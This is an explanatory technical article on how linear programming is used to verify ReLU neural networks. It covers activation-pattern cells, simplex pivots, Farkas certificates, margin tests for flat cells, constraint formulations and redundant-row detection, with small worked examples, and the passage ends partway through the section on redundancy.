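# Linear programming in neural network verification: what it solves and what needs other methods

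## What does a verifier check, and what is a linear program?

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a region. Testing cannot do this, because the region usually holds infinitely many inputs and a tester can try only finitely many. A proof has to use the structure of the network instead. Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common design, compute functions made of flat pieces. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) surveys how this structure allows them to be analysed with the theory of polyhedra and with linear programming, a method from the 1940s for optimising a linear function under linear constraints.

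### Networks and properties

A ReLU network passes an input vector x through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a weight matrix and adds a bias vector. Every layer except the last then applies the function ReLU(s) = max(0, s) to each entry, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of a hidden layer is a neuron, and its pre-activation is its value before the ReLU. A neuron is on when its pre-activation is positive and off when it is negative.

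A verification property has two parts, an input set and a forbidden output set. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem as a search for an input in the input set that makes the network produce a forbidden output, where linear equations and inequalities describe both sets. Any such input is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it once. If no such input exists, the property holds.

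The field's annual competition uses the same convention. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) defines an instance as a network, a property and a time limit. For example, the network might classify handwritten digits, and the property might cover every input within a distance ε of a given image. The specification then lists the ways to fail, which are predictions of any digit other than the one in the image. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

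Tools read these properties in a shared language called VNN-LIB. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that solvers often treat a network as a function on the real numbers, although the deployed network runs in finite-precision arithmetic. The geometry of cells and linear programs applies to the real-number version.

### Three neurons and seven cells

A network with two inputs and three neurons is small enough to work through by hand:

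y = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) − 2.

Its pre-activations are x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂ + 1. Each is zero along a line in the plane and changes sign there. An activation pattern records whether each neuron is on or off, and a cell is the set of inputs that produce one pattern. Three neurons allow 2³ = 8 patterns, but these three lines cut the plane into only 7 cells. The pattern (on, on, off) has no cell because when x₁ and x₂ are both non-negative, x₁ + x₂ + 1 is at least 1, so the third neuron cannot be off.

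| Pattern | Cell | Output on the cell |
|---|---|---|
| on, on, on | x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≥ −1 | y = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 |
| on, off, on | x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≥ −1 | y = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| off, on, on | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≥ −1 | y = x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 |
| off, off, on | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≥ −1 | y = x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| on, off, off | x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1 | y = x₁ − 2 |
| off, on, off | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1 | y = x₂ − 2 |
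| off, off, off | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1 | y = −2 |

On each cell the output is affine, meaning linear plus a constant. Many papers call a cell an activation region or a linear region. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature. One small network in the paper has three, four, five or seven linear regions depending on the definition, because some definitions merge neighbouring cells that share an affine function and some ignore cells with no interior. In the three-neuron network every cell has its own affine function, so all six definitions give seven regions.

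### From a pattern to a list of inequalities

With one hidden layer, the inequalities of a cell come directly from the weights. In a deeper network, later neurons receive x only after earlier ReLUs have acted on it. Fixing the pattern keeps the algebra simple, because each ReLU then just multiplies its input by 1 if the neuron is on or by 0 if it is off.

Write Wₖ and bₖ for the weights and biases of layer k, and Dₖ for the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron of the layer that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Suppose the pre-activations of layer k are an affine function of the input, Gₖx + hₖ. This is true of the first layer, with G₁ = W₁ and h₁ = b₁. The layer then outputs Dₖ(Gₖx + hₖ), and the next layer's pre-activations are

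Wₖ₊₁Dₖ(Gₖx + hₖ) + bₖ₊₁.

Collecting terms gives the recursion

Gₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁DₖGₖ and hₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁Dₖhₖ + bₖ₊₁.

The output layer follows the same rule, so y is affine on a cell. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) describes the multiplication by Dₖ as masking, which sets the rows of the neurons that are off to zero before the next layer uses them.

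Every neuron now supplies one inequality. Let g be its row of Gₖ and h its entry of hₖ. If the pattern has the neuron on, the input must satisfy g·x + h ≥ 0, or −g·x ≤ h. If the pattern has it off, the input must satisfy g·x ≤ −h. Stacking these rows for all the neurons produces a system Ax ≤ d, and the set of its solutions is a polyhedron, an intersection of half-spaces. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) contains a proof that this holds at any depth, with as many inequalities as the network has hidden neurons. For the all-on cell of the three-neuron network the system is

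−x₁ ≤ 0, −x₂ ≤ 0, −x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1.

The formulas for the later layers are correct only if the earlier neurons are in the states that the pattern prescribes, so it must be shown that all the inequalities hold exactly when every neuron is in its prescribed state. Stargalla and colleagues prove this by induction. The first layer's pre-activations do not depend on the pattern, so the first-layer inequalities hold exactly when those neurons are in their prescribed states. If they are, the formula for the second layer is correct, and its inequalities hold exactly when the second-layer neurons are in their prescribed states. The same argument applies to each later layer.

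Their worked example has two hidden layers of three neurons and no biases. The first-layer pre-activations are x₁, x₂ and −x₂. Take the pattern in which the first two neurons of each layer are on and the third is off. The first layer outputs x₁, x₂ and 0, and the second layer's weights turn these into pre-activations x₂ − x₁, x₂ and 0. The pattern gives six inequalities, but x₁ > 0 and x₂ > x₁ imply the rest, and the output on this cell is −x₁. If the first neuron in the first layer were off, the pre-activation x₂ − x₁ would be x₂ instead. The boundary of that second-layer neuron is therefore a bent line that follows x₂ = x₁ where x₁ is positive and x₂ = 0 where x₁ is negative.

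Papers use different conventions for a neuron whose pre-activation is exactly zero. Stargalla and colleagues count the neuron as off, Xu and colleagues count it as on, and Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, count it as both. Counting it as both means that every cell includes its edges, so neighbouring cells overlap along the edge they share. This convention also suits linear programming, whose standard form has no strict inequalities.

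### Facets and barrier certificates

A facet is a flat side of a cell, with dimension one less than the cell's. The all-on cell above is a quadrant of the plane with two facets, the half-lines where x₁ = 0 and where x₂ = 0. The third inequality adds no facet because the line x₁ + x₂ = −1 never touches the quadrant. Deleting that inequality would not change the cell, so it is called a redundant constraint. Crossing the facet x₁ = 0 switches the first neuron off and leads into the cell with output x₁ + 2x₂ − 1. Because the network is continuous, the two cells' formulas agree on the facet, where both give 2x₂ − 1.

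Some properties concern the inputs where the output is zero. A classifier with a single output changes its decision there. Another example is a barrier certificate, a continuous function B that separates safe states from unsafe ones in a system whose state x moves according to ẋ = f(x). In the definition that Ren and colleagues use, the set where B(x) ≥ 0 contains every initial state and no unsafe state, and no trajectory that starts in the set leaves it. If such a B exists, the system is safe.

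When B is a ReLU network, the condition on trajectories becomes a condition on boundary cells, which are the cells containing points where the output is zero. The all-on cell is a boundary cell because the line 2x₁ + 2x₂ = 1 crosses it. Suppose states move directly away from the origin, with f(x) = x. Inside this cell, y then changes at the rate 2x₁ + 2x₂, which equals 1 on the line, so states can cross the line only towards positive y. The other boundary cells need the same check with their own coefficients.

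### Linear programs and the simplex method

A linear program (LP) is the problem of maximising or minimising a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. One standard form is

maximise c·x subject to Ax ≤ d.

The points that satisfy the constraints make up the feasible set. An LP either has a best value, has no feasible point, or has an objective that can grow without limit.

Cells arrive in the right form already. Let the input set of the three-neuron network be the square where x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, and let the forbidden outputs be y ≥ 4. The largest output on the part of the all-on cell inside the square is the answer to

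maximise 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 subject to x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≥ −1, x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1.

George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, solves linear programs by moving from corner to corner of the feasible set. It relies on the fact that if the feasible set has a corner and the objective has a maximum, at least one corner attains that maximum. At a corner in n dimensions, at least n constraints hold with equality. Each step, called a pivot, releases one of those constraints, follows the edge along which the others still hold with equality, and stops where a new constraint prevents further movement.

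Start at the corner (0, 0), where y = −1 and the tight constraints are x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0. Give each of the other constraints a slack variable that measures the room left in it:

s₁ = 1 − x₁, s₂ = 1 − x₂, s₃ = 1 + x₁ + x₂.

Release x₁ ≥ 0 and increase x₁ while x₂ stays at zero. The output rises at rate 2. Meanwhile s₂ does not change and s₃ grows, but s₁ shrinks and reaches zero at x₁ = 1. That constraint blocks, so the pivot ends at the corner (1, 0), where y = 1. In the algebra, x₁ and s₁ have traded places. Substituting x₁ = 1 − s₁ into the objective gives

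y = 1 − 2s₁ + 2x₂.

The positive coefficient on x₂ means that there is still something to gain. A second pivot trades x₂ for s₂ and arrives at (1, 1), where

y = 3 − 2s₁ − 2s₂.

Slacks cannot be negative, so no feasible point does better than 3, and the method stops. It is usually fast in practice, although the number of pivots grows exponentially on some contrived LPs.

### Duality and proofs that nothing is feasible

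The final formula for y amounts to a short proof. Take twice the inequality x₁ ≤ 1, add twice the inequality x₂ ≤ 1, and the result is 2x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 4, so y ≤ 3. Finding the multipliers that give the tightest bound of this kind is itself an LP, known as the dual:

minimise d·λ subject to Aᵀλ = c and λ ≥ 0.

For any λ that meets these conditions, λ·d is an upper bound on the original objective, because c·x = λ·(Ax) ≤ λ·d at every feasible x. The inequality depends on every multiplier being nonnegative. If the original problem has a best value, the best dual bound equals it, a result called strong duality.

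Verification often requires only a feasibility test, which checks whether any point satisfies the constraints without looking for the best one. The blog post *Using the simplex algorithm for SMT solving* explains how an optimisation method can do this. The solver builds an auxiliary LP that always has a feasible starting point and whose best value is zero exactly when the original constraints have a solution. One way is to add the same quantity t ≥ 0 to the right-hand side of every inequality and minimise t. Textbooks treat this as the first phase of the simplex method, which finds a starting corner, but a feasibility test needs no further phase.

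If no point satisfies the constraints, the solver can prove it. In the example, requiring the forbidden output y ≥ 4 on the all-on cell adds the constraint 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 ≥ 4, or −2x₁ − 2x₂ ≤ −5. Adding 2 times x₁ ≤ 1 and 2 times x₂ ≤ 1 to this inequality cancels the variables and leaves the contradiction 0 ≤ −1. The multipliers 2, 2 and 1 are called a Farkas certificate. Farkas's lemma, which dates from 1902, states that Ax ≤ d has no solution exactly when some λ ≥ 0 satisfies Aᵀλ = 0 and d·λ < 0, so every system without a solution has such a certificate.

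Isac and colleagues use a variant fitted to the way their verifier stores a problem, as equations together with a lower and an upper bound on every variable. The output of their toy network is y = f₂ + 2f₃, where f₂ and f₃ are outputs of ReLUs, and the forbidden outputs are y ≤ −1. In the case where both of those neurons are off, their certificate combines the network's equations into

−f₁ + b₃ − 2f₂ − 4f₃ + 2y = 0,

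where f₁ is the output of an earlier neuron and b₃ is the pre-activation of the third. ReLU outputs are never negative, b₃ is at most zero because its neuron is off, and y is at most −1, so the left side is at most −2 and cannot equal zero. Checking this takes a handful of multiplications and no solver. The technique comes from *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), in which the solver assembles the multipliers while the simplex method runs.

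### Fixed patterns and free ones

Every calculation above took the pattern as given. Once the pattern is fixed, most of the common questions reduce to LPs, including whether the cell exists, how large the output gets on it, and whether the zero level passes through it. One exception is checking a barrier certificate for a system with non-linear motion, where the cell is still a polyhedron but the quantity to minimise on it is not linear.

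An LP cannot express the choice among patterns. Its feasible set is convex, so it contains the midpoint of any two of its points. The graph of the ReLU contains (−1, 0) and (1, 1) but not their midpoint (0, ½), so no list of linear inequalities in those two variables can describe it exactly. An exact verifier therefore has to treat "on or off" as a choice, and N neurons allow up to 2ᴺ combinations. The verification problem as a whole is NP-hard.

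Many of the combinations may be empty. Xu and colleagues trained a network with two inputs and a single hidden layer of 20 neurons. It allows 2²⁰ patterns, more than a million, but they counted only 91 cells in the square they studied. A second network, with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons, had 41 cells there out of 32,768 patterns. They expect conflicting inequalities to be common when neurons far outnumber inputs, as in both of these networks. Image networks have many more inputs, so there is less reason to expect conflicts to eliminate many patterns.

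Isac and colleagues describe one standard way to solve a verification problem with LPs. The verifier first drops the requirement that each neuron's output be exactly the ReLU of its input, and solves the LP that remains. If that LP has no feasible point, the property holds. If the solver returns a point that satisfies every ReLU, the point is a counterexample. Otherwise the verifier picks one neuron and solves two copies of the problem, one with the neuron on and one with it off. Each step is an LP, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

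## Why is testing whether an activation pattern can occur a linear program?

The inputs that produce an activation pattern are the solutions of its cell's system Ax ≤ d, so the pattern can occur exactly when that system has a solution. Checking this is a feasibility test, which the first phase of the simplex method performs. Often only part of the input space matters. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), for example, considers the patterns feasible within a given domain. In that case, the inequalities that describe the domain are added to the system.

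### An impossible pattern, step by step

In the three-neuron network, the pattern (on, on, off) requires x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1. With a shared violation t ≥ 0, the first-phase LP is

minimise t subject to −x₁ ≤ t, −x₂ ≤ t, x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1 + t.

The point x₁ = x₂ = 0 with t = 1 satisfies all three rows. Their slacks are

s₁ = x₁ + t, s₂ = x₂ + t, s₃ = t − 1 − x₁ − x₂.

At the start s₃ is zero. Keep it at zero and lower x₁. The violation t falls too, until s₁ reaches zero at x₁ = −½ and t = ½. Now keep both s₁ and s₃ at zero and lower x₂. The last slack, s₂, reaches zero at x₁ = x₂ = −⅓, where t = ⅓. In terms of the slacks,

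t = ⅓ + ⅓s₁ + ⅓s₂ + ⅓s₃,

and slacks cannot be negative, so t is never below ⅓. No input produces the pattern.

The equal coefficients on the slacks also prove that the system has no solution, because they show that the three original rows should be added with equal weights. When each weight is 1, the variables cancel and the sum is 0 ≤ −1, so (1, 1, 1) is a Farkas certificate. The first phase always yields such a certificate when a system has no solution. The dual of the first phase is to maximise −d·λ subject to Aᵀλ = 0, λ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + λ₂ + … ≤ 1, and any feasible λ that makes this objective positive is a Farkas certificate.

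In *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, Gokavarapu (2025) checks such certificates in exact rational arithmetic and proves that they can be short. If a system in n variables has no solution, some certificate uses at most n + 1 of its rows. Multipliers scaled to add up to 1 satisfy n + 1 equations, one for each variable that must cancel and one for the sum. Each corner of the set of such multipliers therefore has at most n + 1 positive entries, and d·λ reaches its minimum over the set at a corner.

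With two inputs, three rows are always enough to prove a pattern impossible, however many neurons the network has. In a network with one hidden layer, if the states of three neurons conflict, no pattern containing those states can occur. If the layer has 20 neurons, one such certificate eliminates 131,072 of the 1,048,576 patterns. In deeper networks, a certificate eliminates a smaller share of the patterns, because a later neuron's row stays the same only while the earlier neurons it depends on keep their states.

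### Cells that are only a point or an edge

Ax ≤ d can have a solution even when the pattern's cell has no volume. LPs need non-strict inequalities because a problem such as "maximise x subject to x < 1" has no maximum. An input that makes a neuron's pre-activation exactly zero therefore satisfies both the "on" row and the "off" row for that neuron, and a pattern may pass the feasibility test when such inputs are the only solutions.

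The pattern (on, off, off) has a cell with nonzero area in the plane, but only one point of that cell, (0, −1), lies in the square where x₁ and x₂ are between −1 and 1. If the third neuron's bias were 0 instead of 1, all three lines would pass through the origin, and all eight patterns would pass the feasibility test there, though only six would have any area. A pattern can also be limited to a line, as when two neurons with pre-activations x₂ and −x₂ are both "on", which happens only where x₂ = 0.

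A verifier can skip these flat cells as long as the input set has full dimension. Each point in a flat cell also lies in a neighbouring cell of full dimension, and because the network is continuous, the output there is the same in both cells. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) instead mixes strict and non-strict inequalities so that no input belongs to two patterns. This works as a definition, but LP solvers don't accept strict inequalities.

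The LP remedy is to ask for some room in every row at once:

maximise t subject to aᵢ·x + t ≤ dᵢ for every row i, and t ≤ 1.

Here aᵢ is row i of A, and t is a margin shared by all the rows. If the best t is positive, every original inequality holds at x with at least t to spare. A small enough move from x in any direction changes each aᵢ·x by less than t, so the cell contains a ball around x and therefore has full dimension. Conversely, if the cell contains a ball with centre x, no inequality can hold with equality at x, because a small step in the direction aᵢ would then violate inequality i while staying inside the ball. The smallest slack at x is therefore a positive margin.

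If the best t is zero, the cell is non-empty but flat. If it is negative, the cell is empty, and −t is the smallest violation that the first phase would have found. One LP therefore tests both whether the cell is non-empty and whether it has an interior. The cap t ≤ 1 keeps the LP bounded even when the cell is not. On the all-on cell of the three-neuron network, for example, the margin would otherwise grow without limit along the diagonal. Fukuda (2022), in *Frequently Asked Questions in Polyhedral Computation*, uses the same artificial bound of 1 to test whether a point lies outside the convex hull of others. The point lies outside if the optimum is strictly positive.

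The test can fail if the margin t is added to rows without variables or to equations. When the earlier neurons feeding a neuron are all off and its bias is zero, its row is 0 ≤ 0. Adding t to that row forces t ≤ 0 even if the cell is large, so the verifier should check rows without variables separately and leave them out of the linear program. Equations, such as those that fix some pixels of an image, should stay in the program without a margin. A positive t then means that the cell has full dimension among the inputs still free to vary.

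*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) applies an earlier version of the idea, using a solver to count the patterns of small networks trained on handwritten digits. Patterns that occur only on shared boundaries could inflate the count, so the method maximises the smallest output of any neuron that is on and counts a pattern only if the result is positive. It requires no margin for neurons that are off, so it excludes most flat cells but not all. For example, a pattern in which two neurons with pre-activations x₁ and −x₁ are both off can still pass the test, even though it occurs only on the line x₁ = 0.

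Ren and colleagues need a different test, because they measure the slice of a cell on which a barrier certificate equals zero. The slice is flat, so a margin on every row would always be zero. Instead, they solve two LPs for each row, which minimise and maximise the row's left side over the slice. If the two values agree, the row acts as an equation on the slice, and the rank of all such rows gives the slice's dimension. A cell with 96 neurons has 96 rows, plus two for the zero level, so the test can take 196 LPs. A single LP would be enough if the zero-level equation were exempt from the margin, but it would miss a case they have to include, where the zero level runs along a facet of the cell.

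Flat cells seem to be rare in trained networks. In *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) enumerated cells by crossing facets. This procedure enters a cell with no interior if two neurons switch at the same facet, but they checked for this and never saw it. The margin LP is still useful in such a search because it also returns a point inside the cell. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022), which also moves from cell to cell, has to start from an interior point.

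### Checking an output property inside one cell

On a cell the output is an affine function of the input, y = Px + q. Suppose the property requires c·y ≤ τ. The check is then

maximise c·(Px + q) subject to Ax ≤ d and the inequalities of the input set.

If the maximum is at most τ, the property holds throughout the cell. If it is larger, the solver's optimal x is a counterexample, because Px + q is the network's true output at every point of the cell, including its boundary.

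For the three-neuron network on the square, the margin LP and the output LP give these answers:

| Pattern | Best margin t | Largest output | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, on, on | ½ | 3 | (1, 1) |
| on, off, on | ½ | 1 | (1, 0) |
| off, on, on | ½ | 1 | (0, 1) |
| off, off, on | ⅓ | −1 | (0, 0) |
| off, off, off | ⅓ | −2 | everywhere in the cell |
| on, off, off | 0 | −2 | (0, −1) |
| off, on, off | 0 | −2 | (−1, 0) |
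| on, on, off | −⅓ | no feasible point | none |

The output never exceeds 3, so the forbidden outputs y ≥ 4 cannot occur, which proves the property from the first example for the whole input square. If the forbidden outputs had been y ≥ 2, the LP for the all-on cell would have returned (1, 1). Running the network on that input gives 1 + 1 + 3 − 2 = 3, which confirms the violation without relying on the solver.

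A verifier could instead add the violation to the constraints and test feasibility. This works well when the forbidden set is a list of non-strict inequalities, since they can all go into one LP. It is less exact when the property is an upper bound, because the violation c·y > τ is strict. Gokavarapu's main example has two ReLU outputs whose sum must not exceed ½. Its infeasibility proof starts from a sum of at least 7/12 and derives the contradiction 0 ≤ −1/12, so it does not rule out sums between ½ and 7/12. Maximising the sum avoids this gap because the dual multipliers prove the bound of ½ itself.

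The check remains an LP for any quantity that is affine in x on the cell, such as a barrier certificate's rate of change when the system's motion is linear. Ren and colleagues tested one such system with four state variables and needed only LPs for this part of its verification.

### Two ways to write the constraints

The systems so far have the n network inputs as their only variables. Each neuron contributes one row, and in a deep network that row is usually dense, with a non-zero coefficient for almost every input. The alternative is to give every neuron a variable of its own. Write pₖ for the vector of pre-activations in layer k. The constraints are then

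p₁ = W₁x + b₁ and pₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁Dₖpₖ + bₖ₊₁,

with pₖ ≥ 0 in the entries of neurons that are on and pₖ ≤ 0 in the entries of neurons that are off. A row now involves only one neuron and those that feed it. The LP has many more variables but describes the same cell. Gokavarapu treats the cell as the projection of this larger polyhedron onto the inputs. With the pattern fixed, the projection needs no elaborate algorithm: substituting each layer's equations into the next eliminates the extra variables, and that is the recursion for Gₖ and hₖ.

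The impossible pattern (on, on, off) looks like this in the larger form:

p₁ = x₁, p₂ = x₂, p₃ = x₁ + x₂ + 1, p₁ ≥ 0, p₂ ≥ 0, p₃ ≤ 0.

Combining the equations gives p₃ − p₁ − p₂ = 1, but the sign constraints make the left side at most zero. This is the same contradiction as before, but the proof must also include the three equations.

For a fully connected network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, the larger form copies the weights unchanged and takes almost no computation to build. The input-only form requires a matrix product for each layer after the first.

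| | 2 inputs | 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Input-only: variables | 2 | 784 |
| Input-only: coefficients | 1,000 | 392,000 |
| Input-only: multiplications to build | 80,000 | about 31 million |
| Variable per neuron: variables | 502 | 1,284 |
| Variable per neuron: weights copied | 40,200 | 118,400 |

These figures are upper bounds because neurons that are off remove some of the work and coefficients from both forms. With two inputs, the input-only form is far smaller. Fukuda puts the simplex method's running time in practice at roughly md³ for m constraints in d dimensions, so it grows faster with the number of variables than with the number of constraints. The input-only form also has shorter certificates, which need at most three rows, whereas the general limit for 502 variables is 503.

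For a 28 by 28 pixel image, which has 784 inputs, the larger form has fewer coefficients despite its extra variables. Convolutional layers widen the gap because each neuron depends directly on only a small patch of the previous layer. In the input-only form, each row's coefficients cover a patch of the image that grows with depth and may eventually include most of it.

The larger form is also easier to change. Switching one neuron only reverses its sign constraint and changes whether its value feeds into the next layer. In the input-only form, the switch changes the coefficients of later layers, as Xu and colleagues point out, so the verifier has to recompute those rows.

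Plate and colleagues use both forms. To optimise over a whole network, they give each neuron an output variable and a binary variable for its state. Setting the binary variable to 1 or 0 turns the neuron's constraints back into the "on" or "off" case. To enumerate cells, they compute each neuron's half-space directly in the input space by propagating gradients forward through the network and evaluating the linearised network at the origin to get the constant terms. The input-only form is usually better for a fixed pattern and a handful of inputs, while a variable per neuron is usually better for many inputs, sparse layers or a search that keeps changing the pattern.

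### One linear program per cell, for a whole network

If the LP for a single cell can be solved quickly, the time needed to verify the network depends on the number of cells. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) bounds this time for two architectures. The bound requires the input set and the set of allowed outputs to be bounded convex polytopes of full dimension, and it holds the input dimension n, the output dimension m and both sets fixed while the network grows.

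Their simpler case is a network with one hidden layer of N neurons. Each neuron switches on a hyperplane in the input space, and N hyperplanes cut n-dimensional space into at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

cells, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. For three neurons and two inputs this is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, the number of cells in the three-neuron network. For 20 neurons and two inputs it is 211. The algorithm has to find the patterns that occur without trying all 2ᴺ, and Ferlez and Shoukry take a known enumeration method for this, which itself solves LPs. On each cell the algorithm then computes the affine output and solves one LP for every inequality in the output specification. With K output inequalities and J input inequalities, the total running time is at most

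K · O(m · n² · Nⁿ⁺² / n!) · LP(N + J, n),

where LP(N + J, n) is the cost of one LP with N + J constraints in n variables.

For a fixed n this is polynomial in N, because LPs have polynomial-time algorithms, but n is in the exponent. A layer of 100 neurons makes at most 5,051 cells with two inputs and about 19 trillion with ten. The result is compatible with the NP-hardness of verification because the hardness proof encodes logical formulas as networks with one input for each variable, so n grows with the number of variables.

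The other architecture is the two-level lattice network. It computes N affine functions of the input, takes the minimum over each of M groups of them, and outputs the largest of those minima. Its output can switch from one affine function to another only where the two are equal, which gives N(N − 1)/2 hyperplanes for each output. The same enumeration works, and its running time is again polynomial in N and M and exponential in n.

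Neither result covers general deep networks. In those networks, the boundary of a later neuron bends wherever an earlier neuron switches, so the weights do not directly give a short list of hyperplanes. Ferlez and Shoukry cite a family of deep networks in which the number of distinct affine functions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A lattice network can represent any network in this family but would have to be exponentially larger. Ferlez and Shoukry's bound measures effort relative to network size, and a network that is easy to verify for its size may represent its function inefficiently.

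Their experiments cover random lattice networks with two inputs, one output and N = M between 8 and 64, with 20 networks of each size. The largest have 2,016 hyperplanes and at most 2,033,137 cells. The time to enumerate the cells grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of cells. The time to check an output bound varied more, because the program stops at the first violation. They also used the networks as controllers of random linear systems and tested whether the next state always stayed in a given polytope, which needs only a different objective in each LP. Every polytope failed the test, so most of those runs ended early with a counterexample.

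## How are redundant constraints found and removed?

A cell's system Ax ≤ d has one row per hidden neuron, whether or not that neuron affects the cell's shape. Xu and colleagues show a cell from their network with two inputs and 20 neurons. Only 4 of the cell's 20 rows define its boundary, so the other 16 are redundant.

This is normal for a network with few inputs. Gaines and Bi prove in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) that the cells of a fully connected ReLU network with n inputs have at most 2n facets on average, whatever the network's width and depth. The theorem holds for all weights except a set of measure zero, which includes coincidences such as two exactly parallel boundaries. Two cells share each facet, so the average is twice the number of facets divided by the number of cells. In the three-neuron network, each line crosses the other two, which divides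 it into three facets. The 9 facets and 7 cells give an average of 18/7, or about 2.6, compared with a limit of 4. The 7 cells have 21 rows in total, of which 18 correspond to facets and 3 are redundant.

With two inputs and 500 hidden neurons, an average cell has at least 496 redundant rows. For an image with 784 inputs, the limit on the average is 1,568 facets, which is no restriction on a network with 500 neurons. Gaines and Bi also prove that every cell has at least as many facets as the smaller of n, the number of inputs, and the number of neurons in the first layer. Removing redundant rows therefore helps most in networks with only a few inputs. Individual cells can differ a lot from the average. In experiments on synthetic data and three benchmark datasets, the distribution of facet counts peaked just below 2n, with a tail of cells that had more, and cells containing data points tended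 to have more facets than the rest.

Facets are worth finding because each one leads to a neighbouring cell. Under Gaines and Bi's assumptions, exactly one cell lies across each facet, and its pattern differs from the current cell's only in the neuron whose row forms the facet. A search that moves from cell to cell needs the complete list of facets.

Redundant rows also slow down other computations on polyhedra. In *On Canonical Representations of Convex Polyhedra*, Avis, Fukuda and Picozzi list the extreme rays of a 15-dimensional cone with a program that pivots from basis to basis. A basis is a set of tight constraints that determines a corner. The program visited 203,956 bases. When they added some redundant non-negativity constraints, it visited 1,960,411 and took nearly ten times as long.

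### One linear program per row

To test row j, loosen it by 1 and see how far the other rows let x go:

maximise aⱼ·x subject to aᵢ·x ≤ dᵢ for every other row i, and aⱼ·x ≤ dⱼ + 1.

Row j is redundant exactly when the optimum is at most dⱼ. To see why loosening the row by 1 is enough, suppose some point y satisfies all the other rows but violates row j, perhaps by a large amount. Along the straight segment from any point of the cell to y, the other rows all hold, while the left side of row j rises continuously past dⱼ. Some point on the segment therefore violates row j by at most 1, so the optimum exceeds dⱼ. This argument works only if the cell is nonempty, so the verifier should run the margin LP first.

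The all-on cell of the three-neuron network gives these results:

| Row tested | Optimum | Original bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −x₁ ≤ 0 | 1, at (−1, 0) | 0 | facet |
| −x₂ ≤ 0 | 1, at (0, −1) | 0 | facet |
| −x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 | 0, at (0, 0) | 1 | redundant |

The dual multipliers for the third row are 1 on −x₁ ≤ 0, 1 on −x₂ ≤ 0 and 0 on the loosened row. Adding the first two rows gives −x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, which implies −x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1, so the third row, x₁ + x₂ + 1 ≥ 0, is redundant.

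In *Combinatorial Redundancy Detection*, Fukuda, Gärtner and Szedlák (2015) state the test with row j removed instead of loosened. The LP for −x₁ ≤ 0 then has no maximum, because x₁ can decrease without limit if x₂ increases to compensate. An unbounded LP also proves that the row is needed, but the loosened version is convenient because it always returns an optimal point.

If row j is needed, that point proves it, because it violates row j and satisfies every other row. Yu and Monniaux (2019) call it an irredundancy witness in *An efficient parametric linear programming solver and application to polyhedral projection*. In the table, (−1, 0) is the witness for the first row.

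When the row is redundant, the proof is a non-negative combination of other rows that implies it. Maréchal, Monniaux and Périn (2017), in *Scalable Minimizing-Operators on Polyhedra via Parametric Linear Programming*, give an example with less obvious weights. The rows −x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 1 and 3x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 make x₁ + x₂ ≥ −5 redundant, because adding 4/5 of the first to 3/5 of the second gives x₁ + x₂ ≥ 4/5. Such proofs are short for the same reason as Farkas certificates, and they never need more than n other rows, so two are enough when there are two inputs.

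A formula for the slacks contains the same multipliers. In the all-on cell, write s₁, s₂ and s₃ for the slacks of the three rows. Then

s₃ = 1 + s₁ + s₂.

This makes s₃ at least 1 whenever the first two rows hold. Fukuda and colleagues prove that in a full-dimensional system, every redundant row has a formula of this kind, with no negative numbers on the right. The signs of those numbers alone are enough to prove that the row is redundant.

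### Rows that touch the cell without bounding it

In the all-on cell, the third row's slack never falls below 1. Avis and Jordan (2025), in *Parallel Redundancy Removal in lrslib with Application to Projections*, call a row like this, whose slack is always positive, strongly redundant. A row is weakly redundant if its slack can reach zero but can't become negative while the other rows hold. Its hyperplane touches the polyhedron that the other rows define but cuts nothing off.

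Xu and colleagues use a simpler test. They reverse the inequality of row j, keep the other rows, and check whether any point satisfies the resulting system. If none does, row j is redundant, as their lemma correctly states. However, they also define a boundary of the cell as any row whose reversed system has a solution, which wrongly includes weakly redundant rows.

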